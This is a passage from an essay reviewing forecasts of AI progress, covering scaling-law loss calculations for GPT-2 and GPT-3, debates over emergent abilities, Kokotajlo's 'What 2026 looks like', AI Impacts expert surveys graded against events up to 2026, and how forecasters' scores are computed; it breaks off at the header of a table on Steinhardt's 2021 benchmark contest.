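L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 = 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60 nats.

The loss falls by 30%, from 2.30 to 1.60. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece therefore doubles, from about 10% (e^−2.30) to about 20% (e^−1.60).

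GPT-3's loss did not fall quite as low as 1.60, because OpenAI stopped training long before the model had learned all it could. A related formula based on computing power puts the loss at about 1.73. These formulas gave some of the most precise predictions about AI from that period. OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the trend with computing power had continued for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure.

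Gwern said the loss halved from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but this seems to mix up units. GPT-2's figure of 3.3 is in bits, while GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the loss fell by about 25%. Gwern then asked what would follow from a further fall of about 30%, which the formula predicted for a model with 1,000 times as much computing power. With the units corrected, that fall would be at least as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which makes the question more pressing than it looked.

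Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect the trend to last forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas began to contradict one another around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also admitted they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and so no way of knowing when to trust them.

They recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models and relatively little on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of models as large as GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla model beat a model four times its size by training on much more text, which showed that developers had been using too little. This result changed the advice on how to divide computing power, but the general expectation of steady gains survived.

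Computing power alone had been a sign for much longer. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, and Gwern credits him with getting the timing roughly right. But Moravec did not specify in his forecast what kind of program would use the computers. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, calculated that BlueGene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005, would have needed about 41 days to train GPT-2, since training took roughly 10²¹ operations and the machine could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ a second.

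Nobody tried to build a large language model in 2005, partly because the methods did not exist. Dynomight argues that nobody knew how good such a model would be or what it would cost, so nobody had a reason to invest in finding out. The scaling laws later removed some of this uncertainty. A reader of Dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected enough text at the time, which is a fair objection to the thought experiment but does not affect the point about investment.

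### Why the loss did not reveal which abilities would appear

A model could learn arithmetic or fail to learn it without any visible effect on the loss curve, because the loss is an average over every word in the test passage and most words have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can only guess among 100 equally likely answers has a loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each of these. If it learns to add perfectly, that loss drops to zero, but the average over the whole passage falls by less than 0.0005 nats. The formula gives a fall of 0.70 nats between GPT-2's size and GPT-3's, which is more than a thousand times as much.

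OpenAI's arithmetic tests on GPT-3 showed this. According to the formula, the model with 175 billion parameters should have an 18% lower loss than the one with 13 billion. The table compares the two models' arithmetic results when the prompt included solved examples.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | About half right | 100% right |
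| Adding three-digit numbers | Under 10% right | 80% right |
| Adding five-digit numbers | Under 10% right | About 10% right |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | Could not do it | Could not do it |

The 18% did not indicate that the larger model would be able to add three-digit numbers but not reverse a word. GPT-3's trouble with reversing words probably has to do with how it receives text, in chunks that are often most of a word long, which gives it no direct access to the letters. It was not just recalling memorised answers when it added correctly. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

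Part of the jump may come from the scoring. OpenAI counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently, it will get a four-digit answer fully right only 6% of the time, but at 95% per digit it will do so 81% of the time. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like sudden improvement on whole answers. But a sum is useful only if the whole answer is right, so the sudden improvement was the one that mattered in practice.

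Before GPT-3 existed, Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth improvement in loss might not reveal which abilities a model would gain. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which inventions are behind the growth. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." Someone could therefore forecast the loss correctly without knowing whether the next model would write working code.

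### Skills nobody had trained

Some people took the models' skills as a sign of more capable systems to come. OpenAI filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, but the model could still translate a little between French and English. This ability was a by-product of training it only to predict text, so it was reasonable to wonder what other abilities a larger model would gain in the same way.

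The abilities GPT-2 picked up as by-products of its training were weak and easy for a sceptic to dismiss. It correctly answered only about 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test built from things people had typed into Google. GPT-3 answered 15% correctly without examples and 30% when the prompt included solved ones. Across 42 tests, average accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. By March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely read yearly survey of the field, had described this ability to work from examples as surprising and mostly absent in GPT-2.

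Other researchers had read similar results as a sign that making models larger would soon stop bringing much improvement. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and supplies its last word, doubling model size had improved the best score by only 1.5%. One group argued from this that further expansion by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Within months GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt, and to 86% with them. The examples made it clear that the answer had to be a single word. They lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so anyone who had tried them only on a small model would have concluded that they hurt performance.

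Other readers shared nostalgebraist's uncertainty about what the examples did. In the forum thread *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, one commenter thought it significant that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, and inferred that some general reasoning ability was growing.

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, gave a more modest explanation. Nobody can learn French from a hundred sentence pairs, so the examples cannot have taught GPT-3 to translate. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, had looked at cases where GPT-3 failed to translate without examples and found that it often hadn't tried. It had produced a blank line or repeated the French. The examples mainly made clear that the user wanted a translation.

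That explanation fits translation well, but not every task. OpenAI gave GPT-3 words with random punctuation inserted between the letters and asked for the original word. The model solved 8% with instructions alone and 67% with 100 examples in the prompt. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so the model seems to have learned something new from the prompt, though OpenAI could not be certain that none had been in the training data.

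### Trying the models by hand

Gwern had pointed out that failure with a prompt cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, although success can prove that it has one. nostalgebraist explained why by contrasting language models with a mouse in a maze. Researchers put food at the end of the maze, which gives the mouse a reason to show what it can do. A language model's training rewards only a likely continuation of the text, which is sometimes a wrong answer because people write a good deal of nonsense. He therefore thought prompting underestimated models' abilities, often by a lot.

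OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president a question asked for, and that only models with about 3 billion got the order of the presidents right. nostalgebraist instead gave the models a dated list of presidents and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. Small models often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses, so their single best answer had understated what they had learned.

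The same reasoning made comparisons between models unreliable. A larger model may do better because it is better at the task or at guessing what the user wants. nostalgebraist noted that on most tests GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model some 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. He wrote that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had shown or nearly all of its extra size was wasted, and that nobody knew which. He added a correction in November 2021 because researchers had since found a way to tune prompts automatically that closed much of this gap for smaller GPT models.

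Successes can also mislead. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves nothing, and a famous poem may be copied from the training text. When a person tries fifty prompts and posts the best result, some of its quality comes from their selection. Gwern measured this selection by counting how many poems it took to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and about five, sometimes three, with GPT-3.

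This was one person's taste, but the same person judged every model, and the change was too large to be explained by mood. nostalgebraist accepted the trend but disagreed with how people interpreted it. He thought language models were like a student who gets half the answers wrong in a mathematics test because he makes baffling mistakes at random, rather than because he never learned half the material. He thought larger models made fewer mistakes, but that the mistakes they still made were no more sensible.

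### From predicting text to general ability

In February 2019, days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". He already believed that the human brain is largely a prediction machine. GPT-2 was also a prediction machine, and it had learned to translate and summarise a little because doing so helped it predict text. He reasoned that if prediction is the basis of intelligence, a program that gets better at predicting may acquire many other abilities.

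In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Alexander compared the best AI of 2019 to "a brain running at 5% capacity". He did not think GPT-2 was already clever. His essay argued about where AI was heading and set no deadlines. The argument was weakest in its inference from the brain to GPT-2, because two systems can both make predictions and still differ in nearly everything else.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin responded to the excitement by reading the unicorn story closely, and found that it did not make sense. GPT-2 had written that unicorns originated when a human met a unicorn, which requires unicorns to exist already, and readers who skimmed missed the contradiction. Constantin's criticism was accurate and gave good reason to distrust first impressions of fluent text. But it concerned what GPT-2 could do in 2019, while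 Alexander's claim was about where the method led. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* likewise called the model's sentences "stunningly fluent" but doubted that predicting words amounted to understanding them.

Gwern made the fuller argument a year later, with GPT-3 as evidence. A program that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict each character of a text. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences it writes begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. The remaining errors are hard to remove, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer or losing track of who has died in a story. To avoid them, a model would have to learn whatever people use to avoid them, including some grasp of cause and effect.

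For years Gwern could find no fault with this argument but still didn't believe it. Gwern thought that scaling might require more text than exists, or that a model might keep collecting trivia without ever learning to reason. Gwern changed position because GPT-3's loss had kept falling as predicted, and because the model had learned to pick up tasks from examples without anyone designing it to. Gwern had expected the gains to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, and admitted to being surprised. This led Gwern to the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once developers have a suitable network design, they need only train ever larger versions on more varied data to get increasingly sophisticated behaviour.

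By December 2026 this prediction had proved broadly right. Systems built on language models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The word "only" was less accurate, because developers also trained models on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and let the models work for longer before replying. In 2020 Gwern had imagined something similar, a model 100 times larger that also learned from images and video and served as the core of an agent practising thousands of tasks, such as coding. According to an October 2025 editor's note on the essay, this has "roughly" happened.

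Gwern was wrong about how other companies would react. In the essay, he called it unlikely that many would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, and said that Google and DeepMind lacked the necessary conviction. By 2022, both were training models larger than GPT-3.

### The case for disappointment

nostalgebraist wrote most of his reply in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with a warning that he no longer stood by all of it. He broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding data and computing power. The loss may go on falling until only the true randomness of language is left. A model that reached that point would have most human abilities. And models gain ability fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

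He accepted the first three claims. His real disagreement was with the fourth, because the first three would still be true if useful reasoning required a model too large for anyone ever to afford. As evidence of rapid gains, the enthusiasts argued that GPT-3 was much cleverer than GPT-2, but he was not convinced.

His doubts came from working on his Tumblr bot. He had read tens of thousands of samples for it and had upgraded it through four sizes of model, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. Each upgrade made an almost imperceptible difference. The larger models went on for longer before writing something absurd, but he couldn't name one thing they had learned to do. He quoted a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, before the text turns into a cheerful film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes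 less often but would still make them.

He also argued that training tends to improve a model's worst skills first, so abilities should grow slowly and together, with hardly any sudden jumps. Arithmetic was the only exception he knew of. In his November notes, he conceded that he had overlooked BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often difficult tests. Its organisers had already shown two tasks on which scores rose smoothly and two on which they rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters. A later reader of his post added that the scores of Google's PaLM model had jumped on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

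His main forecast was that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He was right that they would automate the routine work with words that people already imagined giving to GPT-3. But he wrote that they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict this.

He could reply that he was writing about larger models, and that the later ones were also trained in new ways. This is a fair defence of his claim about size alone, which nobody can now test cleanly because developers changed several things at once. But anyone who relied on his forecast in 2021 would still have expected much less than happened. His criticism of the tests has held up better than his prediction. If prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do, as he argued, then his disappointment with its samples was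 weaker evidence than he thought.

### A forecast for 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with nostalgebraist about GPT-3 in 2020, used the same evidence to write *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a story posted on 6 August 2021 that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He said that he had made up many details and expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. His estimates of the falling cost of computing came mostly from another researcher.

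The forecast later became famous. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", then listed several exceptions. Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo on a new forecast and had an interest in the old one's reputation. The table grades ten of the old forecast's claims.

| Year in the forecast | What Kokotajlo expected | What happened | Grade |
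|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies adapt large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT opened in November 2022 and often stated falsehoods with confidence | Right |
| 2023 | Excitement becomes "insane" and investors fund many new apps | Both happened after ChatGPT | Right |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in the year to December 2024 | Wrong |
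| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | The main American controls came in October 2022 | Right, but over a year late |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves as they work, but soon wander into gibberish | OpenAI's o1 model used long written reasoning successfully in September 2024 | Right idea, too pessimistic |
| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda pervades political content on social media | No rise on that scale appeared | Wrong |
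| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | AI reached a strong human level in late 2022 | About three years late |
| 2025 | Developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Models that reason at length before answering became standard | Mostly right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious paid work | Agents do much of the programming at leading AI companies | Right |
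| 2026 | The internet splits into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Nothing so tidy happened | Wrong |

Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about what companies would build and in what order. He predicted chatbots, then a wave of unreliable apps, then models that think for longer, then working assistants. This required him to go well beyond the loss curve and imagine what people would do with the models. When he misdated a technical advance, he usually put it too late. In politics, however, he overestimated how much propaganda and division AI would cause by 2026. His passing reference to "Harris' election" in 2024 was also wrong.

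He also missed image generators, which became one of the main AI stories of 2022. His account of that year includes models that learn from images and video, but no programs that draw pictures from a description, although OpenAI had shown DALL-E seven months before he wrote.

The post gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure its calibration, and it is famous partly because its predictions did well. Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had been lucky or vague. He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate forecast of their own from 2021, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" to anyone who could.

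## What did AI researchers expect when surveyed?

Surveys record wrong predictions as well as right ones, unlike collections of remembered predictions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and several colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, keeping most of the questions the same. The answers show what researchers expected before GPT-2, a few months before ChatGPT and almost a year after it.

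### Two surveys six years apart

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Those who replied had similar backgrounds to those who did not, but fewer citations on average. AI Impacts then contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the same conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses (17%) between 12 June and 3 August 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

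Both surveys listed 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and proving new theorems. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible, meaning one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each person judged only a few milestones, so each milestone had few respondents. In 2016, 42 people judged writing a school essay and 27 judged writing a bestselling novel.

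Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked others for the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 50 years. They then turned each person's three answers into a smooth curve of probability over time, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

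### Dates for text, code and music

Scott Alexander, who saw GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence, compared the two surveys with later events in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk. His dates for the 2016 survey match the median answers of respondents who named a year themselves, not the dates in the paper. Those medians exclude everyone who received the other version of the question.

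The table gives both sets of dates for 2016. The 2022 dates come from Alexander because the later papers only plot them on a chart. The years achieved up to 2023 follow his grading, for which he consulted three judges.

| Milestone | People who judged it in 2016 | 2016 survey, date in the paper | 2016 survey, Alexander's date | 2022 survey, Alexander's date | Year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
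| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 36 | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 46 | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 38 | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 47 | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 38 | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
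| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 42 | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 38 | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | Arguable by 2025 |
| Compose a song that passes for a new one by a particular artist | 41 | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | Arguable |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 27 | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | No clear case by December 2026 |

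Essay writing is Alexander's best example of the 2016 panel's foresight. He wrote that the experts predicted 2023, "exactly right", but the paper gives 2026 in its first paragraph. Both figures summarise the same survey correctly. The 2023 figure probably rests on about twenty people, since only some of the 42 received that version of the question. Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence that either version produced better forecasts, so they combined the two.

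By the paper's dates, the 2016 panel predicted all six of the milestones that Alexander counted as achieved too late. Its errors ranged from one to four years and averaged about three. The 2022 panel also predicted all six too late, by almost six years on average, although it was surveyed much closer to the events.

### Why the first panel looked better than the second

Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 panel "mind-boggling". Using his own dates for all 32 milestones, he counted six that the experts had predicted too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

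Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, reached a similar but milder verdict. He judged that the panel had expected about nine milestones by February 2023 and that ten had happened. He also calculated the panel's Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. The panel scored 0.21, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The panel would have done worse if it had placed every milestone one and a half times as far away (0.26) or correspondingly closer (0.29).

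These comparisons suggest that the panel got the general pace about right but was much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and giving every milestone a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the panel. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to the experts because he rounded most of their probabilities down, but even a somewhat better score would show little skill at predicting the order.

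Alexander found that the 2022 panel had done far worse. Nine milestones had arrived before the dates it gave, and the experts had thought eight of those early arrivals less than 10% likely. Some had already happened when the experts answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker only in 2027. It expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, although programmers had already been using Copilot for a year. ChatGPT then met five more milestones within four months of the survey's close, all of which the panel had placed four to ten years away.

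The errors about poker and Python concern systems that already existed, so they reflect ignorance or misjudgment of those systems more than poor forecasting. Respondents may have suspected a trick when they saw an achieved milestone on the list, or assumed the question meant something harder. Alexander considered this, but pointed out that they had done equally badly on the milestones ChatGPT was about to meet, which could not have caused the same confusion.

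Alexander explained the difference between the panels with a joke called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to place it about 30 years away. Alexander suspected that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. If researchers always answer "in about six years" and the event happens in 2023, those who answered in 2016 will look almost exactly right and those who answered in 2022 will look foolish, although neither group knew anything about the date.

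If this were the whole explanation, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if respondents had stuck to their calendar dates.

His tables also show how much respondents relied on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. For eight milestones, including transcribing speech and imitating a Taylor Swift song, the median answer fell from ten years to five. The experts had noticed that AI was getting closer to these goals, but expressed this by choosing the next smaller round number. Many of them worked on computer vision or robots and, as Alexander noted, may never have thought about such questions before.

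### Wording and grading

Small changes in wording had large effects, most of all on the question of when AI would match humans at everything. In 2016, most respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up as they answered.

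The same inconsistency affected the milestones. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Levermore notes that others, asked how likely such a song was within ten years, gave a median answer of 27.5%. Forecasts also differed by where researchers had taken their first degree. Those who had taken it in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this in 74 years.

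Grading was also inexact. Levermore counted the school essay as not achieved by February 2023, because he had found no convincing case of ChatGPT earning high marks on its own. A reader of his post sent a history teacher a ChatGPT essay on the whaling industry, and the teacher gave it 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met the standard. In his tables, Alexander counted speech transcription and making a video from a new angle as achieved when he graded the 2016 panel, but not when he graded the 2022 panel.

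Some of the supposedly achieved milestones look less certain if their descriptions are taken literally. The full description of the Python milestone allows the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but models like the one behind Copilot had learned from public code, which contains many sorting programs. The factual questions milestone required a system that found its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT could not do when it launched. Beating several poker professionals at one table is also different from winning a tournament with thousands of entrants. A strict grader could therefore excuse some of the 2022 panel's mistakes, but would also have to rate the 2016 panel's dates for the same milestones as less accurate.

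### The 2016 survey graded again in December 2026

The 2016 panel expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so most of its shorter forecasts can now be compared with events. Its dates were a few years too late for language and programming, and too early for several physical tasks and games. It expected AI to win at Angry Birds by 2019 and to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts. Levermore had noticed this pattern in 2023. The panel looked unbiased partly because its early and late errors cancelled out.

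The music milestones are harder to judge. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI-generated country singer called Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of paid country downloads. A song needs far fewer buyers to lead that chart than to enter the Top 40, but the Top 40 milestone only required a song "good enough" to enter. The Taylor Swift milestone depends on whether experienced listeners can distinguish an imitation from the artist's own work, so an imitation's popularity is not enough to show that it has been met.

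The largest errors were in mathematics. One milestone was for AI to routinely, and without help, come up with and prove theorems good enough for today's top journals. The 2016 panel's forecast was 2059 using the paper's method and 2066 using Alexander's. The 2022 panel's forecast was 2037.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, as the newsletter Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November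 2026).

AI could therefore prove publishable theorems in large numbers by late 2026, more than 30 years before the 2016 panel's date and about ten years before the 2022 panel's. It is less clear whether AI could also invent the theorems, since people chose the problems in these cases and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A strict grader might wait for a system that chooses its own questions. But the surveys asked only whether a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, and even if that took several more years, the forecast of 2059 would still be far too late.

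The 2016 panel expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. The 2022 panel predicted 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human had scored 90.

The favourable verdict on the 2016 panel is therefore only partly right. The panel was roughly right about how many milestones would be reached in the first six or seven years, and its dates for language and code were close enough to be useful, but it was wrong by decades about the hardest intellectual work on the list. The 2022 panel, which Alexander found disappointing, was much more accurate about that work because it had moved the theorems 29 years closer and the Putnam competition 24 years closer. These were two of the three largest changes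 in the survey, though few people in 2023 would have thought they deserved the most credit.

### How the dates moved in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited authors from six leading publications and conferences instead of two, paid respondents $50 each and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample probably does not explain the changes in answers since the previous survey.

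| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The gap between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations grew from 77 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, then shrank to 69 in 2023. In 2023, respondents who named a year put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away.

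The shorter-term forecasts changed less. The dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because about 14 months had passed and anyone who predicted the same number of years as in 2022 would have moved each date more than a year later. However, in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 milestones with the 2016 survey and found that researchers in 2023, even after ChatGPT's release, gave later dates for 15 of them.

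However, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 296 researchers from the same two conferences, surveyed in 2019, expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 panel had, so expectations did not move steadily later over those years. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many questions. Since wording can affect answers this much, the difference may not reflect a real change of opinion.

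Estimates for when AI could write a bestselling novel fell by about six years between 2022 and 2023, but those for proving publishable theorems barely changed. The 2023 panel's combined forecast put the theorems 22 years away, in 2045, and a solution to a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. The milestone ruled out further human input and Alpöge guided the proof, so it may not strictly count. But the panel clearly did not expect anything like it within three years.

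Grace and colleagues saw the effects of wording and the wide disagreement between individuals as signs that the experts were not accurate, and recommended using their answers alongside other evidence. More recent panels have also been too cautious about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

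### What language researchers believed about scale

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had the best opportunity to foresee GPT-3's successors. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and to guess how many of their colleagues would agree.

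Although 480 people completed the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years. This group was about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were heavily overrepresented, researchers in Asia were underrepresented, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter.

One statement was a strong form of the scaling hypothesis, that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed. On average, they had guessed that 47% would, the largest error of this kind in the survey. Michael and colleagues concluded that popular discussion of ever larger models did not reflect the views of most researchers.

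A researcher could reject this statement and still expect great progress from scale, if they thought that one important problem would need a new idea. In fact, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, and 51% thought that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, which Bender and Koller had denied. Opinion on understanding differed by region, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe.

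Other answers show more clearly that many researchers expected the trend to change. About 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Half believed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, and 51% believed that it would require strong assumptions designed by experts. And 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

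It is too early to judge whether the 17% were right, because their statement covers the rest of the century. The systems of 2026 also owe part of their ability to training methods that go beyond enlarging the models of 2022. The belief in explicit linguistic structure has held up less well, because language models now translate, summarise and answer questions for more than a billion people without anyone having built a grammar into them.

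## How accurate were professional and crowd forecasters?

Professional forecasters and regulars on forecasting websites underestimated progress on tests for language models in 2021 and 2022, but their errors on other AI questions were often overestimates. Several organisations asked such forecasters about AI from 2019 onwards. Unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, who answered a few unfamiliar questions in one sitting, these forecasters put probabilities on precisely defined outcomes and earn money or reputation for accuracy.

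### How to score a probability forecast

A forecast of a test score is usually a curve that shows how probability is spread over all possible results. The median is the point that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the forecaster sees a 5% chance of a result below it and a 5% chance of one above it. About one result in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals, so a single miss proves little, but frequent misses mean that the forecaster was overconfident.

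Intervals alone would be a poor basis for prizes, because anyone could give a range from 0 to 100% and never miss. The logarithmic score also rewards precision. It divides the probability that a forecaster placed around the actual result by the probability that a flat curve would have placed there, and takes the logarithm. Suppose a bold forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 50% and 60%, and a cautious one between 40% and 80%. If the result is 57%, the bold forecaster scores ln 10, or 2.3, and the cautious one scores ln 2.5, or 0.9. If the result is 67.5%, the cautious forecaster still scores 0.9, but the bold one scores minus infinity for having ruled it out, so it is sensible to leave a little probability on unlikely results.

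For yes-or-no questions, many tournaments use the Brier score, on which the 2016 survey panel got 0.21. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so honesty pays (lower is better). Superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record, averaged 0.081 on a broad set of questions in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

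### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high school students, with no answer choices. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90% on it. The best model at the time of the contest scored 6.9%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, on which guessing scores about 25% and experts score almost 90%. The other two benchmarks used images and video.

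| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
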